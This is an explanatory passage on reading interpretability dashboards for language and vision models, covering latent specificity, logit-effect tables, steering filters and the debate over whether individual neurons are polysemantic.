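P(s) then cancels, leaving P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). The numerator is 1 if every character in the string belongs to an Arabic Unicode block, and one in 10 billion otherwise. Arabic script makes up about 0.13 per cent of tokens, so a fully Arabic string scores ln(1/0.0013), about 6.6, and a string with any non-Arabic character scores about −16. For tokens that are only a fragment of a character, the researchers sample real occurrences and count how often the fragment is part of an Arabic character.

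Colouring the bars by this score shows that Arabic script accounts for 81 per cent of the tokens on which latent 3450 is active. The share rises from 25 per cent when the latent is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. Even 25 per cent is about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the data, so the weakest activations are not random. A similar latent from a second model, trained from a different random start, was more specific at low activations, so some of the impurity in latent 3450 may be due to chance in one training run.

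Bricken and colleagues also weighted each activation by its strength, because strong activations change the model's predictions more. Suppose a latent has 1,000 activations of strength 0.5, a quarter of them on Arabic, and 500 of strength 6, 98 per cent of them on Arabic. Arabic then accounts for 49 per cent of the activations but 88 per cent of the total activation strength. In the weighted chart for latent 3450, most of the total activation strength came from Arabic text.

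Latent 3450's sensitivity is lower than these figures might suggest. It misses the prefix "al-". It also misses the first part of many Arabic characters, because the model's tokenizer splits them into two tokens and a different latent fires on the first. Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activations and the thresholded proxy over 40 million tokens, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity. If the latent were simply on or off, that correlation and a specificity of 81 per cent would imply a sensitivity of about 68 per cent, but this is only a rough guide because its activations vary in strength.

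The same colouring shows only a thin sliver of Arabic in the histogram of the nearest neuron, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages and also promotes Russian and Korean tokens. Bricken and colleagues suggest that unrelated languages can share a neuron with little interference because they rarely occur together. Latent 3450's direction has weights of magnitude at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative, so the latent is not a slightly sharpened copy of some other neuron either.

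The proxy can be wrong. It counts punctuation in an Arabic sentence as non-Arabic, which makes the latent look less specific than it is. For a latent that responds to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues examined a sample of tokens on which the proxy and the latent disagreed, and in all but two cases the latent was responding to real DNA. The proxy had missed strings such as "TGG AGT" because they contain a space. When a bar is impure, its examples are therefore worth reading before concluding that the latent is not specific.

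### Rating specificity with a language model

No list of characters can identify mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To colour the histograms of such latents, Templeton and colleagues asked a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to compare each latent's description with text on which the latent fired. The rubric had four scores:

| Score | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the text |
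| 1 | Related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the marked token |
| 2 | Loosely related to the marked token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the marked text |

Templeton and colleagues rated about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Strong activations all matched the descriptions well, but weaker ones were less specific. The bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transport latent fired weakly on instructions about which holes to use for particular machine parts. A human annotator had earlier seen the same decline when scoring bands of activation for Bricken and colleagues' latents on a 14-point rubric. Templeton and colleagues chose the four latents because they were easy to describe, but activations of randomly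 chosen latents also got much better ratings than those of neurons.

The ratings depend on the description as well as the latent. If the description were "San Francisco landmarks" instead of "the Golden Gate Bridge", some of the weak activations would score higher. The broader description would also cover many more tokens on which the latent does not fire, so the latent's sensitivity would fall.

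Templeton and colleagues could measure sensitivity only roughly, because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. They checked the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language.

A critical post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that the bridge latent's median activation gets a score of 0. The latent can still score very well at the top of its range, because so few of its activations are there. Take again the 10,000 activations that fall into four equal intervals of 9,179, 753, 62 and 6. Suppose that 45 per cent of those in the weakest interval are on the concept, as are all those in the other three. The true specificity, the share of all activations that are on the concept, is then about 50 per cent. But in a panel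 with five examples from each interval, about 86 per cent of the examples would be on the concept. The post proposes printing beside each group of examples the share of activations it represents.

How much this matters depends on how much the weak activations affect the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried about them, since the largest activations have the most influence, and note that setting the weakest ones to zero can improve specificity without making the autoencoder's reconstructions much worse. Commenters on the critical post replied that later parts of the model may still use weak activations, perhaps by combining several. Bricken and colleagues could show that stronger activations have larger effects in their one-layer model, where a latent's influence on the output is nearly linear, but they concede that the argument is not conclusive for deeper models.

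Someone using a latent as a detector can ignore activations below a threshold, but this lowers sensitivity. Suppose that in the worked example, 821 of the latent's 8,000 correct activations are above a quarter of its maximum, and no incorrect ones are. Setting the threshold there would raise specificity from 80 to 100 per cent but lower sensitivity from 16 to 1.6 per cent.

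## Reading the table of promoted and suppressed tokens

The logit-effect table shows how a unit affects the output, while the examples and the histogram show what makes it fire. The table depends only on weights, so a page can have a full table for a unit that has no examples.

### Where the numbers come from

Current language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the list.

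Suppose a unit adds its direction d to the list, multiplied by its activation f. If nothing after that point changed, the scores of all the tokens would change by f times

z = W_U d

The table shows the largest and smallest entries of z, usually ten of each. An entry of 1.5 means the token's score rises by 1.5 for each unit of activation.

Some units sit one step earlier. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes a set of neurons and then uses an output matrix, W_out, to turn them into something it can add to the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the neurons themselves, so their directions need the extra matrix:

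z = W_U W_out d

For a single neuron, d is 1 at that neuron's position and 0 elsewhere, so W_out d is the neuron's column of the output matrix.

Only the differences between entries matter. The model exponentiates and normalizes the scores to get probabilities, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A unit with activation f multiplies the odds of token s against token t by exp(f(zₛ − zₜ)), where zₛ and zₜ are the tokens' entries in the table. If the entries are +1.5 and −1.5 and the activation is 2, the odds increase by a factor of exp(6), or about 400.

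The real change would be much smaller, because the formula leaves out the final normalization. Before multiplying by W_U, the model divides the list by its overall size and applies a learned scale to each position. If the divisor were 10, the factor would fall from 400 to exp(0.6), or 1.8. The divisor depends on the text, so no fixed table can include it.

Researchers handle the final normalization in different ways. EleutherAI uses the plain product. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pass the direction through the normalization first, as do Gur-Arieh and colleagues. This applies the learned scales, which can reorder the tokens, and makes the numbers comparable between latents. But it normalizes the direction on its own, whereas the model normalizes the sum of its layers' outputs. It also discards the direction's length, so the entries no longer give the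 change in score per unit of activation.

The formula also omits every indirect path, in which later layers use the unit's output to compute their own contributions. A unit in the last layer has no such paths, but a unit in the first layer of a six-layer model also acts through five later layers, so its table may describe only a small part of its effect.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a dashboard for a unit of GPT-2 that has a separate table at every token. The values make sense if each table gives the effect of the activation one token earlier, where the model predicts the token. Four of the tables, matched to activations in this way, have these extremes:

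| Active token | Activation | Most promoted | Most suppressed | Gap per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "." | −0.17 | acity +2.1 | ixel −1.9 | 23 |
| "In" | 0.30 | ixel +3.1 | acity −3.8 | 23 |
| "large" | 1.50 | rou +9.7 | acity −17.6 | 18 |
| "exp" | 1.39 | eu +0.7 | an unprintable character −25.1 | 19 |

When this unit's activation is negative, the promoted and suppressed tokens swap places. The highest scores after "exp" are close to zero, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is about as large as after "large". All the scores have probably shifted down together, which has no effect on probabilities. The gap per unit of activation is smaller at strong activations, which would be expected if a strong activation enlarges the vector that the normalization divides. The top tokens also change, from "ixel" to "rou" to "eu", which a single table for the whole unit would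 not show.

### Every unit has a top ten

Pythia-70M, a small language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If the entries of z were random draws from a normal distribution, the largest would typically be about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean and the tenth largest about 3.5. A reader should expect a top ten in that range even from a unit with no particular effect on the vocabulary.

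A coherent list can be weaker evidence than it looks. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar rows in W_U, so a direction that happens to align with "hair" will also raise "Hair" and "hairs". Some tokens also have rows with unusually large norms, which give them large entries for many directions. The worst cases are "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in training.

The entries for the whole vocabulary are more informative than the top ten, and four statistics summarise them. The mean μ is a shift that all tokens share, so it doesn't affect probabilities. The standard deviation σ measures the overall size of the direct effect. The other two describe the shape:

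skewness = average of ((z − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Positive skewness means the extreme entries are mostly promoted tokens, and negative skewness means they are mostly suppressed ones. Kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and grows when a few tokens lie far from the others. Suppose 49,990 tokens follow a bell curve and ten lie ten standard deviations above its mean. Those ten tokens raise the standard deviation by only 1 per cent and the skewness to about 0.2, but they raise the kurtosis to about 1.8.

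Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested whether high kurtosis marks units with a single meaning. They took neurons that earlier researchers had found to promote one clear concept and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95 per cent in OLMo 7B. In a later OLMo model, the median kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, mostly in the middle and final layers. High kurtosis is a useful sign of a single meaning, though glitch tokens can also produce it. Low kurtosis is harder to interpret because some units, such as those that track position or adjust the model's confidence, have little to do with particular words.

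### Two latents of Pythia-70M

The pages for these two latents are on Neuronpedia, and each latent comes from a dictionary of 32,768. According to the configuration panel, the source is the MLP's output, after W_out, although the pages' "MLP Post" heading might suggest that the directions are combinations of neurons. The table is therefore W_U d, with no multiplication by W_out.

| | Layer 0, latent 26176 | Layer 2, latent 23805 |
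|---|---|---|
| Most promoted | že 1.51, imize 1.48, iqu 1.44 | ½ 4.08, Ń 4.05, ł 3.73 |
| Tenth most promoted | umper 1.37 | line breaks and spaces 3.52 |
| Most suppressed | nar −1.46, subway −1.37, gomery −1.37 | ographically −1.73, ptions −1.59, iled −1.53 |
| Tenth most suppressed | inpatient −1.27 | rooms −1.32 |
| Firing rate | 0.060 per cent | 0.223 per cent |
| Automated description | references to cleanliness | negative sentiments or critiques |

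The first table looks like noise. The promoted and suppressed values are almost equal in magnitude, and the promoted values fall only from 1.51 to 1.37 over ten tokens. If the mean is near zero, these values fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of a little under 0.4. The suppressed list includes both "outpatient" and "inpatient", but this is unremarkable if related tokens have similar unembedding rows.

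One possible pattern is that none of the ten promoted tokens begins with a space, whereas eight of the ten suppressed ones do. The latent might slightly promote tokens that finish a word over tokens that start a new one. With only 20 tokens, this pattern could also be due to chance. Comparing the average entry for tokens with and without a leading space over the whole vocabulary would test it. Nothing in the table suggests cleanliness, but the latent is in layer 0, so it could still have a large effect through the five later layers.

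In the second table, the suppressed side is similar to the first latent's, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.4. That puts the top promoted token about ten standard deviations from the mean, far beyond what a bell curve would produce. Eight of the ten promoted tokens are single odd characters, because Pythia's tokenizer splits rare characters into bytes and displays each byte as a stand-in character. All eight represent bytes in the range that UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, reserves for the second and later bytes of a character. The latent probably helps the model finish a non-English letter or a symbol after writing its first byte, much as the Arabic latent promotes byte fragments of Arabic letters.

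This reading is unrelated to Neuronpedia's description, "negative sentiments or critiques". The description may still be right about what activates the latent, but a reader can't check because the page, like the first one, shows "No Known Activations". Neither latent is dead, since their firing rates imply about 2,500 and 9,400 activations in the dashboard's sample of 4.2 million tokens, but the pages lack the extracts. The second table is good evidence about the latent's output if a check shows that the same byte fragments don't top the tables of many unrelated latents, but it gives little evidence about what activates the latent.

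When a dashboard has no activating examples, the table can sometimes help to find some. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote about 1,600 prompts for each. Some prompts were sentences that a language model wrote from output-based descriptions, and the rest were random sequences of the promoted and suppressed tokens. In the residual stream, 62 per cent of the latents fired on at least one prompt, but only 9 per cent did in MLP layers. About three quarters of the latents that fired did so on just a start marker followed by a single token. Because the researchers tried so many prompts per latent, a success doesn't establish that the latent fires in ordinary text, but it does provide a starting point for further study.

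### When one table mixes several effects

A unit may have low kurtosis because it promotes several unrelated groups of words. z is linear in d, so if d is the sum of two parts, each entry of z is the sum of the parts' entries. Suppose one part raises 12 words about riding by 3 each, and the other raises 40 words about instructions by 2 each. The top ten words in the table will all be about riding, although the second part affects more words.

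Avrahamy and colleagues built a method, ROTATE, to separate such parts using only the weights. It starts with one of a neuron's weight vectors, w, and searches for a vector v that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis(W_U v)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards a vocabulary table in which a few tokens stand out. The second penalises v for pointing away from w, and λ sets the balance between them. The method then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, so that it has to find something else. It does this 50 times per vector, and the researchers call the results vocabulary channels.

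A single table can mix several different effects of one neuron. For example, a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has positive activations on code with comparison operators and minus signs, and negative activations on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". When the activation is positive, one of its output channels promotes the words "negative" and "positive", another promotes closing brackets, and a third promotes dashes. Other channels suppress "wasn't", "until" and "wait" when the activation is positive and promote them when it is negative. An ordinary table would draw its ten tokens from whichever of these groups had the largest entries.

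The researchers also checked whether the channels merely reorder the original table. For 20 neurons, 97.1 per cent of the channels' top tokens were outside the table's top 200. They measured this on the vectors that help to decide when a neuron fires, not on the output vectors. The channels therefore contain new information, but the neuron may have little to do with those tokens, whose median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000.

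There is some evidence that it does. Searches from different random starting points found nearly the same channels. In another test, the researchers inserted a neuron's output vector into the model in place of a word and had the model describe it. Removing a channel from the vector reduced the share of that channel's tokens in the answers by 87 to 90 per cent, while removing a different channel increased it slightly. However, they had to make the vector hundreds of times larger to get sensible answers, so the test is better evidence about what the vector contains than about what the neuron does in ordinary text.

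### Input features and output features

EleutherAI's 2024 study distinguished "input features", which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, from "output features", which have a recognisable effect on predictions. One latent in Pythia fired on function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common, and a language model could not describe it from its activating examples. The latent's table of promoted tokens listed "her", "she", "herself" and other female pronouns, and the model then revised its description to say that the latent promotes such pronouns. Tests that ask which texts activate a latent can't assess this description, because it covers only the latent's effect on predictions.

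Gur-Arieh and colleagues read and compared two descriptions for each of 100 latents of Gemma 2 2B, one from activating examples and one from the table. Both descriptions of each latent had passed their tests. The two were similar for 41 latents. For 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 the table gave a broader concept, and for 13 there was no clear relation.

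Arad and colleagues turned the distinction into two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent's activation far above normal. They then measure how much this increases the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest, with a small adjustment for its rank.

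They scored 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both.

One latent in layer 8 of the smaller model fires on "primary", and its table is full of variants of that word, but its output score is close to zero. When the researchers raised it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The table therefore lists what the latent detects, while its effect is to promote words that follow. This is probably because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a direction that represents "primary" as an input also lines up with "primary" in the output. By contrast, a latent in layer 22 has a table of variants of "hair" and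 an input score of zero. Raising it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

The input score measures only whether the table repeats the activating tokens. A latent that fires on words about tourism and promotes the names of resorts would therefore score zero, although its inputs are easy to describe.

### Predicting which units can steer a model

Steering raises a unit's activation during generation to push the text towards a concept. Researchers have often chosen latents to steer by their activating examples. Arad and colleagues tested the output score as a filter instead. Without the filter, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the 20 listed tokens. Keeping only latents with output scores above 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. Part of the gain is expected, because the filter and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

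Their second test avoids this problem. It uses AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods in which a language model judges whether a steered text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table gives the scores for two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
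| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The researchers report a two- to threefold improvement over the original benchmark. Compared with their own rerun, however, the filter improved scores by 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31. Asking the model in the prompt still worked about twice as well.

The filter also failed to help in a later test on a smaller model. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, following AxBench's own procedure. Averaged over the number of latents kept, the results were slightly worse than with no filter. The two studies used different judges, instructions and rules for choosing how strongly to steer, so the size of the model may not be the reason. Liu and colleagues did improve on no filtering by 23 per cent when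 they selected latents by having a language model consider descriptions of both the inputs and the outputs.

### An agent that interprets both ends

Those descriptions come from DAFI, an AI agent that Liu and colleagues presented in September 2026. It describes what activates a latent, what the latent promotes, and how the two are connected. To find what the latent promotes, DAFI increases the latent's activation in texts where the latent already fires and records which token scores change. This captures indirect effects that W_U d omits. The researchers use the table only as a starting hint, because in early layers it often repeats the activating tokens.

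The agent tests each statement separately. For the input statement, a language model writes sentences that should activate the latent and closely related sentences that should not. The output statement scores higher for covering promoted tokens and lower for covering suppressed ones, which discourages vague descriptions. A judge model rates the proposed connection from 1 to 5. The agent then revises whichever statement scored badly, for up to ten rounds. On 250 latents of Gemma 2 2B, the share that passed all three tests rose from 8 to 80 per cent. The agent sees its scores and keeps its best attempt, so some of that increase may come from having several tries.

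The input and output statements both passed for 215 latents. A language model, with review by the researchers, judged that the two statements described the same concept for 29 per cent of these latents. For 64 per cent, the concepts were different but connected. For example, one latent fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The remaining 7 per cent had no clear connection, such as a latent that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst". The boundary between the first two groups is not sharp. The researchers put a latent that fires on trucks and promotes "freight" in the second group, but others might put it in the first.

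Two people checked the judge's ratings on 40 latents, without seeing the ratings or each other's answers. One agreed with the judge on whether the explanation was good enough for 38 latents, and the other for 37. They agreed with each other on which of the three groups a latent belonged to only 70 per cent of the time. Both were co-authors of the paper, and with only 40 latents, the true rate of agreement with the judge could plausibly be as low as 80 per cent. They also rated whether an explanation seemed plausible given the evidence, which is a weaker test than using it to predict what the latent would do in a new text.

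## Deciding whether the examples show one thing or several

A panel of examples can look mixed for three reasons. The unit may respond to several unrelated things. It may respond to one broad property that the reader hasn't noticed, such as when a unit that detects yellow produces a panel of canaries and bananas. Or the model may have to produce the same output in several contexts, so the unit has one function even though its inputs differ in subject.

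The choice affects what a reader can predict. Someone who thinks canaries and bananas are unrelated can expect the unit to fire on more canaries and bananas, but can't predict what else will activate it. Noticing that both are yellow lets them predict lemons too. If the examples share an output, the unit should fire wherever that output is appropriate, even in a text on a new subject.

### The cat and car neuron

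Neuron 4e:55 in Inception v1, which responds to cat faces and car fronts, became the standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things. Researchers read it as evidence for superposition, since cat faces and car fronts rarely occupy the same part of a picture and would seldom interfere. On this reading, the pairing is arbitrary, and studying the neuron alone reveals almost nothing about how the network works. Bricken and colleagues concluded from such cases, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, that neurons are not "a natural unit for human understanding".

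A second example comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others. In the same network, a neuron that detects cars seemed to pass its signal to a group of neurons that detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing the car signal among the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it.

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since withdrawn both readings. In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had mistaken ordinary generalization for arbitrary packing. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, explains that 4e:55 detects V shapes. Its positive side responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the noses of cars and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat. Its negative side responds to round faces, balls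 and wheels. (Inception v1 replaces negative activations with zero, so the negative side presumably refers to the value before that step.)

Earlier researchers relied heavily on synthetic visualizations, images optimized to excite the neuron. The network's training set contains so many cats and dogs that the optimization tended to add whiskers and fur, and readers took the neuron for an animal detector. Cammarata kept the optimization close to the activations that real images produce, and looked at what lowers the neuron's activation as well as what raises it.

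People can find a common shape in almost any few pictures if they look for one, so the V-shape interpretation needs support from new cases. The fox is weak support because its face resembles a cat's. The fireboat is better support because there is no reason to expect a cat or car detector to respond to spray. A stronger test would be to choose V-shaped objects without looking at the neuron's activations, count how many excite it, and then try cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V.

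Cammarata similarly reinterprets the "dog" neurons as detectors of objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, as both dogs and cars can. If the network had spread the car signal across dog neurons, some later neuron should combine their outputs to recover it. Cammarata finds no neuron that does this, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition requires.

Shrinking a network tests the two accounts more directly. According to Leiphone, Cammarata cut one curve-detecting layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. Under superposition, the ten remaining neurons should each have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, each remained interpretable and responded to a wider range of related features, including one that replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. But curves are common in photographs, and superposition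 is most useful for concepts that rarely occur together, so the experiment doesn't test the theory where it is strongest.

Cammarata also improved the architecture without changing the network's size or training data. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99 and 100 per cent. If the same number of neurons later sufficed, a shortage of neurons can't explain why so few were easy to interpret before.

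### Sorting a mixed panel

The first step with a mixed panel is to separate positive activations from negative ones. In Llama and Qwen models, a neuron's activation is a product of two factors:

f = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t))

In a SwiGLU layer, a neuron's activation is f = Swish(g · x) × (u · x), where x is the layer's input vector and g and u are learned weight vectors. The first factor acts as a gate. It is close to g · x when g · x is large and positive, and lies between −0.28 and 0 when g · x is negative. The neuron adds f times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations have opposite effects. A dashboard panel that ignores the sign of f can therefore mix examples of both effects and make them look like a single unclear function.

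The sign of a gated neuron's activation doesn't show whether the gate was open. If g · x is 4 and u · x is −3, the gate is open and the activation is about −11.8. If g · x is −1.3 and u · x is still −3, the gate is nearly shut, but its slightly negative output is multiplied by the negative u · x to give an activation of about +0.8. Sorting by sign alone would group this weak example with strong positive ones that arise in a different way. Latents are never negative, so their examples don't need this sorting.

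The next step is to group the examples on each side. Grouping by subject is quick, but it assumes that the unit's behavior depends on subject. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire instead grouped activations by cause and effect. For neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later components it affected. They then clustered activations with similar circuits and called each cluster a mode.

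For the cat and car neuron, this would mean checking whether the same edge detectors activate it on both kinds of picture and whether the same later neurons use its output. If so, cats and cars belong to one mode. If detectors for cat parts activate it on cat pictures and detectors for car parts activate it on car pictures, and different later neurons use its output in each case, it has two modes, even if "V shape" describes all the pictures well.

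Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They call some neurons "genuinely polysemantic", though the number of modes is small. Weighting modes by effect is sensible for explaining what a neuron usually does, but less helpful for finding rare behaviour, which may belong to a mode with little weight.

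Grouping alone can't reveal a shared output, so the third step is to look at what the unit writes. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, shows that the neuron promotes the token "John" both times. An automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John. The gate is open only for the neuron's negative activations, so the neuron adds the negative of its output vector w, and a reader will find "John" among the tokens that w suppresses.

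Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which extends the logit-effect table to include indirect paths. Researchers make a small change to the residual stream at one layer, measure the resulting change at the final layer, and average the response over many texts to get a matrix J. The effects of an output vector w on the vocabulary are then W_U J w instead of W_U w. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

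That figure measures something narrower than whether neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because it always adds a multiple of the same vector. The same vector will therefore appear on both prompts, and the finding is that it usually carries one recognisable concept. Superposition predicts otherwise, since a neuron shared by cats and cars should add a little of "car" to every picture of a cat. But if each neuron carries only a faint trace of many other concepts, those traces could be too weak to stand out in a list of tokens.

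The last step is to test each group on new inputs. For the "John" neuron, a reader could replace John the Ripper with Hashcat, another password cracker. If the neuron fires as strongly, it responds to the software rather than the name. The reader could then try prompts about Lennon or Keats that call for "John". If the neuron fires on all of them, "adds John" predicts well when it fires. If it fires only on the cracker and the Gospel, it has one output but an arbitrary list of triggers, so knowing the output would not be enough to predict when it fires.

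*Do we need sparsity afterall*, a post on Gemma 2 2B, reports that some neurons that appear polysemantic on single prompts may become interpretable when a researcher compares their activations across minimally different prompts. A researcher can also hide one group of examples, describe the unit from the others, and check whether the description predicts the hidden group. For 4e:55, "V shapes" would predict the fireboat, but "cats or cars" would not.

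### How many neurons have one job

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron sides have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

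Part of the difference comes from how researchers count. The 90 per cent refers to sides, so a neuron that detected V shapes on one side and round shapes on the other would count as two successes, though it might have counted as one failure under the older practice of judging the whole neuron. Each neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model may also have to cover far more than a neuron in a large model.

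The figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One Qwen neuron's strongest activations concern the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones also involve other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Lowering the threshold therefore changes the neuron's description from one topic to a main topic with several related ones. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small.

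A percentile threshold is also a problem because neurons fire at different rates. If the researcher inspects the top 1 per cent of tokens for every neuron, a neuron that fires on 0.1 per cent of tokens will be inactive on nine tenths of the sample, while one that fires on 10 per cent will show only the strongest tenth of its activations. Cammarata prefers to take each neuron's own range into account and treats the overall score as a rough guide.

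The *Titanic* neuron also shows how a tool can make a neuron look polysemantic. It seemed to have unrelated functions, but on many of those tokens it was detecting that "boat" came next. The tool determined the context from only the text before the token, so its results didn't show the connection. A dashboard that ends its extracts at the active token would leave out the same evidence.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron begins with one pattern and adds neighbouring ones as training continues. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Leiphone illustrates this with a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, then extends to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli.

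Such neurons may well develop this way, and a researcher can check by watching one change during training. But that doesn't settle whether the final neuron has one meaning. Nobody who had seen only the flowers and the broccoli would predict the dogs. A long enough chain of associations can connect any two subjects, so if we judge by whether some examples let us predict the others, a neuron like this one does several things that share a history.

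### The case that neurons are still polysemantic

Many researchers still hold the older view. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) call polysemanticity a key barrier to interpreting language models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* says a neuron may take part in several apparently unrelated computations. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports three sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone's understanding covers less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internals. Hilton could be right even if every neuron were readable, because knowing what each neuron does is only a small part of knowing how millions of them work together.

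The best evidence from SAEs is that they find concepts no single neuron isolates. Cammarata could fairly say that the neuron closest to the Arabic latent represents one broad concept, non-English languages. But the model distinguishes Arabic from the others using a combination of neurons. So a model can have both readable neurons and concepts spread across neurons. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations matter. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

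Cammarata disputes the claim that SAEs always yield cleaner units. Leiphone reports that in the squeezed-layer work, the latents responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing the circuits behind a model's outputs. But sparsity means that few units are needed, and those units can still be hard to describe.

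Distinguishing polysemanticity from superposition resolves some of the dispute. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as something a researcher observes and superposition as one possible cause. Concepts might lie at right angles to one another but along directions that don't match individual neurons, so every neuron would look mixed without any superposition. The model might also represent concepts nonlinearly, or build representations from parts that aren't concepts. Evidence against superposition in one circuit therefore doesn't show that each of its neurons has a single meaning.

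Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that the two sides are looking at different parts of the network. Linsefors expects compression in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs it much more and compression everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, autoencoders may be the better tool for the residual stream even if MLP neurons are readable on their own.

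Goodfire's results may also depend on the kind of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that the router's sorting accounted for much of the neurons' selectivity in two other mixture-of-experts models. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends less on what the token is.

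Across 23 models, inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within a fixed rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single prediction by reading neurons therefore requires reading far more of them in a large model, though this is not evidence that any one neuron is harder to read.

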